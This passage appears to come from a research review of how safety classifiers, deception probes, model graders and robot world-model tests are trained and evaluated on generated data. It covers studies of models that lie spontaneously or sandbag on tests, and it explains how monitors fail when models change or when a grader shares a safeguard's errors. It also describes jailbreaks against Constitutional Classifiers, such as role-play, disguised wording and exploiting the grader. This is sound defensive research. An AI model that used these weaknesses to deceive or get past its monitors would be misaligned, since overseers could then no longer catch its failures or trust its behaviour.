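| NSFW_Detector (trained on real images) | 0.78 | 0.68 | −0.11 |
| NudeNet (trained on real images) | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| MultiHeaded (trained on generated images) | 0.69 | 0.82 | +0.12 |
| LLaVA (general-purpose model) | 0.67 | 0.87 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4V (general-purpose model) | 0.87 | 0.83 | −0.04 |

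MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images and, as expected, did worse on real ones. The gap was wider for violence, where it scored 0.53 on generated images and 0.25 on real ones.

However, the two sets contain different pictures, and one may be harder than the other. LLaVA wasn't trained specifically for this task, yet its gap on sexual images was larger than MultiHeaded's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that all of MultiHeaded's gap comes from its training data.

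A smaller experiment by Qu and colleagues controls for content. They started with real images that three classifiers, all trained on real images, had labelled correctly. They then redrew the images as oil paintings or cut them into grids, two formats common in the gallery. After they removed versions whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painting effect grew stronger or the grid got finer. Since the content stayed the same, the format must have caused the errors. The reverse experiment, turning generated pictures into realistic photographs, would test a classifier like MultiHeaded.

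Training on both real and generated images helped. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on most of their collection and tested it on six datasets. It scored 0.85 on real images and 0.79 on generated ones, while GPT-4V scored 0.84 and 0.67. Part of the gain on generated images may come from their similarity to the training data, because one of the two test sets with generated images was a held-out part of the same collection.

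### How a probe learns

A linear probe, the most common kind, takes in the activations at one layer of the model as a list of numbers h. Training finds weights w and a constant b that separate the two classes, and the predicted probability of harm is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

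Generated training data can make a probe depend on superficial cues. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that when the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, particular words revealed which kind each one was. They got better data by first asking for a variety of situations. They tested the probes on outside datasets, but GPT-4o labelled those too, so the test can't detect misjudgements that GPT-4o made in both the training and test data.

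Checkervarty's study comes closer to isolating the effect of the generated data, because each comparison changes only the training examples and keeps the probe, the model it reads and the test conversations the same. The main model was Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Four other language models each wrote up to 590 training conversations per probe. The 14 test sets cover different kinds of conversation, such as medical notes or replies that ignore a newly supplied document.

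| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC when the generator had only a definition and an example | 0.84–0.90 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.67–0.79 |
| AUROC when it also had a list of the kinds of conversation | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.71–0.93 |
| AUROC after training on data from the tests' own sources | 0.98 | at least 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of a probe trained on one generated kind and tested on the other generated kinds | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
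| The same with conversations from existing datasets | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The third row shows that all three tasks are easy with the right data, so the shortfall in the first two rows comes from the generated conversations. Generating more conversations wouldn't remove it, because the AUROC levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 even when all the generated examples were of the same kind as the test examples. With examples from existing datasets, it reached 0.99 or 1.

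The last two rows suggest that developers who measure coverage on generated data alone may overestimate it. A probe seemed to carry over to new kinds of conversation much better when all the conversations were generated. This may be because generated conversations of different kinds share a style, which makes them more alike than real ones.

Covering many kinds of conversation matters more for some tasks than for others. To get half of the possible improvement on one kind of conversation, a probe needed about 7 to 11 generated examples of that kind, whatever the task. With a mixture of kinds, the median was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions, where a probe that has learned to spot unjustified refusals has learned little about replies that contradict a document.

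Larger generators didn't always produce better data. For instruction following, a probe trained on data from a 550-billion-parameter generator had an AUROC of 0.71, while one trained on data from a 70-billion-parameter generator had an AUROC of 0.88.

The comparison still favours existing data somewhat. The existing examples share sources and labelling methods with the tests, and language models helped to write some of them. A small set of examples from the tests' sources also determined when to stop training every probe, including those trained on generated conversations. A developer without such a set might get worse results.

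### Lying on request and lying unprompted

Developers often train a lie detector by telling a model to lie and recording its activations. This gives them plenty of clearly labelled examples, but a deployed model that deceives users usually does so without being told to.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained probes on spontaneous and instructed lies from Llama 3.1 70B. In some scenarios the model was told to deceive, while in others it only had an incentive to. The table shows how well the probes did on responses from the incentive-only scenarios. The first row gives balanced accuracy, using the best combination of text positions for the probe trained on instructed lies. The other rows are for probes that chose among three labels, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

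| Task | Trained on spontaneous behaviour | Trained on instructed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Telling honest from deceptive responses | 93.4% | 89.3% |
| Recognising fabrication | 92.5% | 16.4% |
| Recognising omission | 77.1% | 39.3% |
| Recognising honest responses | 94.5% | 99.5% |

The probe trained on instructed lies lost little accuracy on spontaneous ones when it only had to separate honest from deceptive responses. When it had to identify the type of lie, it missed most lies but almost never misclassified an honest response. A probe trained on spontaneous lies was 98% accurate on instructed ones.

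The two sets were also labelled differently. The instruction determined the label of each instructed response, while GPT-4.1 Mini judged the spontaneous ones. In a sample, the judge agreed with a human rater on 85% of responses for fabrication and 82% for omission. A probe trained on spontaneous lies could learn the judge's biases and score higher in the test as a result. Luikham also suggests that noisier labels may have made that probe rely less on details of the scenarios.

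In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. They trained probes on lies in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and measured how often a lie scored higher than a truthful answer to the same question, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe's training data | Model | Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies |
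|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 8 billion | 0.90–1.00 | 0.61 |
| The model's own answers | 70 billion | 0.90–1.00 | 0.72 |
| Answers written in advance | 8 billion | 0.90–1.00 | 0.54 |
| Answers written in advance | 70 billion | 0.90–1.00 | 0.53 |

At the threshold the researchers used, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The overall AUROC was still high, at 0.94 and 0.98 respectively, because more than 90% of the lies in the test were lies the models had been instructed to tell.

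Comparing each lie with a truthful answer to the same question removes differences between scenarios, but it doesn't make the lies equally obvious. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that many spontaneous lies were subtle, and some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer, so some of the misses may be labelling errors. Differences in how obvious the lies were may also explain why Luikham's instructed probe did so much better, since its test scenarios contained an explicit incentive to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't train a probe on spontaneous lies alone, so their results can't show how much better one would do.

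Evidence on other behaviours is thinner. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covers models that deliberately do badly on tests. Deception probes gave one such model higher scores when it was underperforming than when a password restored its full ability, but they failed on another model. The researchers then trained probes on maths answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been told to underperform. This design confounds intent with ability because the Llama model is weaker than the models under investigation, so even its honest answers may resemble deliberate failure.

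Checkervarty cites work by Nathalie Kirch and colleagues, who found that the effect of the generation method varies greatly by behaviour and is strongest where the intent behind a response matters more than its wording. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and identifies training data as the biggest difference between them. Some probes presented as deception detectors had in effect learned to detect false statements.

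### When the model changes

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model. If the developer updates the model and keeps the old probe, the same conversation can produce different activations, and the probe may misclassify them.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change in an ICLR workshop paper, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier had a confidence above 0.8 in 72% of its wrong answers.

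Confidence stayed high because, under the formula for p, it depends on how far w·h + b is from zero in either direction. Noise can move this value for a toxic comment from well above zero to well below it, and the classifier then labels the comment harmless with high confidence. An operator who monitors average confidence could easily miss the failure. To detect it, they need to run labelled examples through the updated model.

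Sahoo and colleagues describe the simulated change as a turn of about 1°, but their formula implies about 31°. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, which gives the noise a total length of about 0.6, while the original embedding has a length of 1. They also report a collapse after shifting every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. Such a shift should hardly affect the AUROC of a linear classifier, because it changes every score by nearly the same amount and so preserves their order. The experiment shows that a classifier can fail while its confidence stays high, but not that a small update would cause such a failure.

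The paper's claim that safety training makes a model's embeddings harder to classify has another problem. The paper compares an untuned model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference could come from model size.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested real updates to two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method, and in about 14% it left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70. The damage also depended on the probe's task:

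| Probe | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests versus safe ones that sound unsafe | 8% | 0% |

Small changes in AUROC can hide larger losses in detection at the strict thresholds that a safeguard needs. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, the share of high-stakes cases it caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

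The high-stakes probe was the only one trained entirely on artificial text, and it was neither the most nor the least fragile. This result doesn't suggest that generated data makes a probe go out of date faster, although the probes also differed in subject.

Retraining a probe on the updated model's activations typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, learns a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the old probe. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost performance, and often nearly all of it. The personal-information probes, for example, returned to their pre-update AUROC of about 0.86.

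A lie detector does not always need retraining after the model is updated. When Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained theirs after preference training that limited how far the model could change, the rate of undetected lies stayed about the same.

Generated training sets make retraining easier because a developer can run the saved conversations through the new model and collect its activations. The requests in those conversations remain useful, but replies written by the old model may not, because the new model may lie or refuse differently.

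## Evidence from tests and graders that are themselves models

Developers often test a safeguard with the same kind of generated data that trained it. One language model writes the test attacks, another grades the answers, and a robot may run its trials inside a generated video. A score from such a test is independent evidence only if the test's errors have different causes from the safeguard's errors. Otherwise the test misses the same cases as the safeguard, and the score overstates how well the safeguard works.

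Take 1,000 harmful requests. A guard classifier wrongly passes 100 of them, and the model that grades the classifier would also wrongly pass 100. The share that escapes both is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If the errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the requests, or 10. If the correlation is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 4.5%, so both miss 5.5%, or 55.

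The developer sees only the reported miss rate. If the grader raises no false alarms, it flags 900 requests as harmful and checks the classifier on those. With independent errors, the classifier misses 90 of the 900, so the reported miss rate is 10%, which is correct even though the grader is imperfect. With a correlation of 0.5, the classifier misses only 45 of the 900, and the reported rate is 5%. When the grader and classifier have equal miss rates, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by one minus the correlation, so if they missed exactly the same requests, the reported rate would be zero.

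Training a classifier on a grader's labels can make their errors more correlated, because the classifier learns the grader's mistakes too. This may be why, in the MART experiments, scores from the reward model that had selected the training data showed a much larger improvement than human annotators' ratings did.

Generated test cases cause a separate problem, which is that they can leave out whole kinds of real attacks. Suppose a fifth of real attacks are of kinds that the attacker model never writes, and the safeguard misses half of those and 5% of the rest. The generated test would show a miss rate of 5%, but the real rate would be 14%. A perfect grader wouldn't help, because it would only grade the attacks in the test. This limit applies to any automated attacker that is used for both training and testing, as GPT-Red is.

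### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. These percentages can't be used in the formula above, because a yes-or-no safety label has only one wrong answer, so two graders that are both wrong always agree.

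Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which corrects for accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the example above, the classifier and the grader each judge 90% of the requests correctly, so they would agree on 82% by chance. With a correlation of 0.5 they agree on 91%, and CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. On questions with more than two options, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

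Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA, which measures how much models' mistakes overlap, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. More accurate models make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors are shared.

Nine models graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. The scores rose with the similarity between the grader and the graded model, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate graders. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the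 Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

A model is also less useful as a source of training labels when it is similar to the model being trained. In 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, a stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels gained more when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy.

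A follow-up paper, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), measured the correlation used in the formula. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

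The task is unrelated to harm, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings. Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap in errors. The arithmetic is the same whatever makes two errors coincide, but errors may be more or less correlated on difficult safety cases than on difficult sentences.

### Graders that favour their own answers

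*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models when it acts as a judge. Counting how often a grader picks its own answer can't establish self-preference, because that answer may be the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank a grader gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside graders give the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answer higher than the outside graders did.

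Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names is of little use as a precaution. Removing the scoring guide didn't weaken the bias either.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every grader it tested that takes both images and text, though GPT-4o showed relatively little. The bias can extend to related models. Among graders built on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores for how one model rated another showed this bias.

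These studies measured general quality. In safety testing, self-preference is probably a smaller problem than harms that both the grader and the defender miss. A grader that scores every version of a defender slightly too high can still show whether the latest version improved, but comparing versions won't reveal a kind of harm the grader doesn't recognise. Graders can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attacker that tries many candidates will collect false positives, which are attacks the grader wrongly counts as successful.

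### Whether a grader from another developer solves the problem

A grader from another developer can't favour its own answers, but it still shares many of the defender's errors. Only two of the 36 pairs among Kohli's nine models share a developer. Even if those two had the highest correlations, the other 34 would still average about 0.38.

The choice of grader matters, though, because the correlation between two models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The table applies these figures to the classifier that misses 10% of harmful requests, again with a grader that misses 10%:

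| Correlation of errors | Missed by both, out of 1,000 | Reported miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 10% |
| 0.16 (Kohli's least similar pair) | 24 | 8.4% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's average) | 45 | 6.1% |
| 0.60 (Kohli's most similar pair) | 64 | 4.0% |

Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by different amounts in their two sets of questions. In the set with 71 models, the increase was about 2 percentage points, less than the roughly 5 points associated with one standard deviation more accuracy in either model. In the larger set, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8.

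*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test of robot world models, provides some incidental evidence on whether different models make the same grading mistakes. A ByteDance model and an OpenAI model judged from video whether a robot had succeeded. They agreed on 90.1% of the videos, and people who checked a random sample of those disagreed with the shared verdict 3% of the time. If two graders agreed this often but made errors independently, both would be wrong on at most about 0.3% of the videos they agreed on. Assuming the two models have similar error rates, the correlation between their errors is about 0.3, although some of the 3% may be human mistakes.

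Graders of different types may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when their instructions warned against reading too literally. The evidence couldn't show whether these shared errors came from shared training or from something in the task, such as unstated conventions.

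Adding more graders has little effect once their errors are correlated. A panel of k graders whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.18 votes, and adding similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while nine independent graders with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar sets of items, the panel did worse than its best member.

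People can check the requests that both the safeguard and the grader passed, which matter most. Suppose the test contains 1,000 harmless requests as well as the 1,000 harmful ones. Someone who reads 200 of the requests that both models passed will find about two harmful ones if the models' errors are independent and about ten if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. This check only works for requests in the test, so it doesn't fix poor coverage.

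### Testing robots in generated worlds

In generated tests for robots, a world model replaces the whole environment. It generates the images that the robot's policy reacts to, and a person or another model scores the resulting video.

Such tests take much less human work than real ones. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real trials. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to repeat a public leaderboard's tests of eight policies, completing 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each in 100 hours on one graphics processor. Every policy can also start from the same image, whereas people can never reset a real table perfectly. And testers can place a generated hand beside the gripper without putting anyone at risk.

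The most extensive comparison with real trials so far that also covers safety is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025). It describes a version of the company's video generator Veo 2 that predicts four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. The researchers used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored the eight-second videos, and the researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials.

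### Ranking policies

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that the simulator accurately ranked the eight policy versions in familiar scenes. The researchers then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built the same scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would reduce success the least and unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it rests on only four kinds of change. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach a correlation that high about 7% of the time.

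Later work reports even higher correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies with a world model called HF-WM, and *BWM* (2026) gives results for several world models on a benchmark called WorldArena. Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the WorldArena models again, including the two that had scored highest there:

| World model and test | Policies | Compared with | Correlation |
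|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | 8 | Real robots | 0.989 |
| HF-WM | 6 | Real robots | 0.983 |
| Ctrl-World on WorldArena | 5 | RoboTwin simulator | 0.986 |
| BWM on WorldArena | 5 | RoboTwin simulator | 0.978 |
| Ctrl-World on WorldFailBench | 5 | RoboTwin simulator | 0.173 |
| BWM on WorldFailBench | 5 | RoboTwin simulator | 0.039 |
| DW05, the best on WorldFailBench | 5 | RoboTwin simulator | 0.597 |
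| RoboTwin itself, run twice | 5 | RoboTwin simulator | 0.942 |

Ctrl-World scored 0.986 in one test and 0.173 in another that used the same conventional simulator and number of policies, probably because the second comparison was harder. WorldArena chose policies with different levels of ability, so a world model mainly had to separate weak policies from strong ones. Zhang and colleagues used a different mix of policies and calculated the correlation within each task before averaging. The two groups may also have adapted the world models differently. Random variation doesn't explain the low scores, because a second run of RoboTwin reached 0.942.

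The HF-WM test was also easier because the world model received the actions each policy had taken in its real run, so the policy never had to react to a generated image.

Checking whether an update made a robot less safe means comparing two similar policies, which is closer to the harder test. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some world models ranked two well-known policies in the reverse of their real order. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the world model.

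### Predicting failure rates

A high correlation between predicted and real success rates doesn't mean the predicted rates are accurate. If a world model halved every policy's failure rate, the correlation would still be 1. The Veo simulator predicted lower success rates than the real trials, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model turned failed grasps into completed tasks, and its predicted success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Further training on alternative actions reduced the error to 7.1 points. Because some models overestimate success and others underestimate it, a developer can't apply the same correction to all of them.

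Safety engineers also need to know how a robot fails. Zhang and colleagues had experts sort each failure into planning errors, such as choosing the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The seven world models' estimates of how often each type occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with a 6-point difference between two runs of the conventional simulator. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of runs and at placing it in 16%. In one world model, these rates were 6% and 46%, so engineers relying on it would have focused on placing the block instead of grasping it.

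Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of nearby conditions between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. The world models underestimated the change in 95% of comparisons. When a bottle stood at a slightly different angle, for example, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven world models predicted any fall, and both predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. This is the most important result for a safety filter, because the filter has to intervene at this kind of boundary, and a test that underestimates the change will make a late intervention look early enough.

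Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, suggest one reason for such errors. If a model sees only one action from each starting situation, it can fit its training data without learning what a different action would have done. They created the missing alternatives by changing the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for example by releasing an object too early, and ran the results in a simulator to see which ones failed. A released world model gave 79% of 484 failing sequences a score above 0.5, the threshold for predicted success. Its AUROC for telling failures from successes was 0.497, no better than guessing. *MiraBench* (2026) reports that this tendency to wrongly predict success is pervasive across 12 model configurations, and that realistic images are a poor sign that a model follows the robot's actions.

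Training on altered demonstrations of this kind cut the 79% to 30% and raised the AUROC to 0.743, but it also raised the share of successful runs that the model marked as failures from 31% to 38%. Fresh failures by the robot's own policy helped much less. With equal numbers of failures, they produced an average gap of only 0.014 between the model's scores for successes and failures, compared with 0.124 for the altered demonstrations. On a set of longer tasks that contributed no failures to the training, the AUROC stayed at chance. The model had seemed safe on those tasks because it gave a high score to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low scores to 99% of successes. A test of a world model therefore needs both real successes and real failures, and the failures must come from running the robot or a trusted simulator.

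### Finding hazards

Google DeepMind's researchers also used the Veo simulator for red-teaming. They generated scenes that each contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered out the unsuitable ones. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

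This shows that a generated world can reveal a real hazard before anyone gets hurt, but the report gives examples without a hit rate, so we can't tell how often the simulator's warnings are false or how many hazards it misses. The filter could also leave gaps, because it and the robot's policy both belong to the Gemini family. The simulator had trouble with small objects and close contact, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Many accidents involve close contact, and some take longer than eight seconds to develop.

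*RedVLA* (2026) reports how often real robots behaved unsafely in scenes that its researchers had set up to be dangerous, with a knife on the target object and cups in the arm's path. Two policies that normally succeeded more than 90% of the time behaved unsafely in over 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

Generated worlds are most attractive where real tests are impossible, but the evidence for them is weakest there. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to show places such as a mine, an operating room and a nuclear facility. The scores correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, so the edited backgrounds hardly changed the ranking inside the world model. But no robot had worked in those places, and dust or uneven ground in a real mine might change the ranking a great deal.

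The least informative way to test a safety filter is in the same world model it was trained in. In Seo and colleagues' driving example, a car in the world model could jump out of a forbidden area to safety. A filter that had learned to rely on that escape would pass every test in the same model. Wang and colleagues call this a common-mode failure, in which shared data or representations cause two parts of a system to fail together. A second world model trained on the same recordings might include the same escape.

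Developers can measure false warnings by rebuilding a random sample of the predicted accidents with props. Missed hazards are harder to count, but developers could hide hazards from past accident reports among the generated scenes and see how many the test finds. If it found 12 out of 20, they would know that the test misses roughly 40% of known hazards.

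## Evidence from safeguards in production

Two companies have published enough to examine in detail how they train safeguards for public chatbots on generated data. Anthropic trains classifiers on generated conversations to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to write attacks and trains its GPT models to resist them.

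### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifier. It starts from a constitution, a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier would block many more harmless questions. Anthropic turns these rules into training data using the usual steps for a guard classifier and a few additions. A "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to refuse, writes requests and both harmful and harmless answers to each one, and another model filters out accidental refusals. Programs and language models then translate the texts, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known attacks. The helpful-only model also reads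 descriptions of known attack techniques and writes new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several messages. Anthropic also adds harmless requests collected by contractors.

This process can miss a kind of harm that nobody listed, or an attack unlike any of the described techniques. But once someone notices a gap, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data quickly.

The first version had an input classifier, which read the user's request, and an output classifier, which read the answer as Claude wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the answer stopped.

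### Thousands of hours against a prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active, and gave them ten forbidden questions about weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary reflects the low end of that interval.

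A language model graded each answer by how many details it shared with answers from an unguarded model. None of the 113 reports reached half the unguarded level of detail on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. No report matched the full level of detail on more than five questions.

According to Sharma and colleagues, the best attackers mostly exploited the grader rather than the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored points through their length. These tactics made the prototype look weaker than it was. One apparent universal jailbreak was due to a software fault that testing the classifier alone would not have revealed. The fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had raised a flag.

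The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable in a product. The bounty shows that generated data can train a very strict classifier to resist skilled attackers. It is much weaker evidence that a classifier with a tolerable number of false alarms would resist them too.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a second pair of classifiers on a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted content and rules that covered only chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate of automatically generated attacks, including techniques held out of the training data, from 86% to 4.4%. Running them required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. With rules covering all four types of weapon, the same method had a false-alarm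 rate of about 1.74% on real traffic.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page on the project, reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a strategy that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal. The successful strategies included disguised wording and role-play.

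The bounty and the challenge involved similar amounts of effort but had different outcomes, probably because the prototype blocked far more requests of every kind. The questions and participants also differed. The number of hours spent attacking a system therefore means little unless its refusal rate is also reported.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The classifiers also stayed the same all week, while in production the company could have updated them after studying the attacks.

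The grader was a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. A model trained to avoid harmful content may grade it poorly. The effect was small, because regrading would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions, and most users ran the grader again.

Simon Willison, a software developer, criticised Anthropic for counting only universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on some questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter criterion because a novice making a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. Based on the best result in the bounty, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

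But the steps aren't independent. In the bounty, the model answered the hardest question in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. An attacker could also use a textbook for the steps that the model won't explain. Willison's objection therefore holds for attackers who already know part of the process, while the stricter criterion suits complete novices better.

### What later versions changed

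*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design, which checked requests and answers separately. The input classifier could miss a harmful request that an attacker had scattered through harmless text. The output classifier could miss a harmful answer written in disguised terms, because it never saw the request that explained them.

The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They made it by letting their existing input classifier read the answers as well, which needed no new kind of training data. The blind spot had come from the text each classifier received, so training on more examples of separate requests and answers would not have removed it.

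The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the next two versions were designed to use less. In the third system, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a larger one. In the fourth, a probe on Claude's internal activations does the screening. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

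| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

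The reduction in computation is large and easy to measure. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would still have come out at least this far ahead about a quarter of the time. Under the same assumptions, the fourth system would have beaten the first by at least the observed margin about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments before testing the third system.

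Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In the newer paper's comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the drop is about 32%. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

### Training the probe

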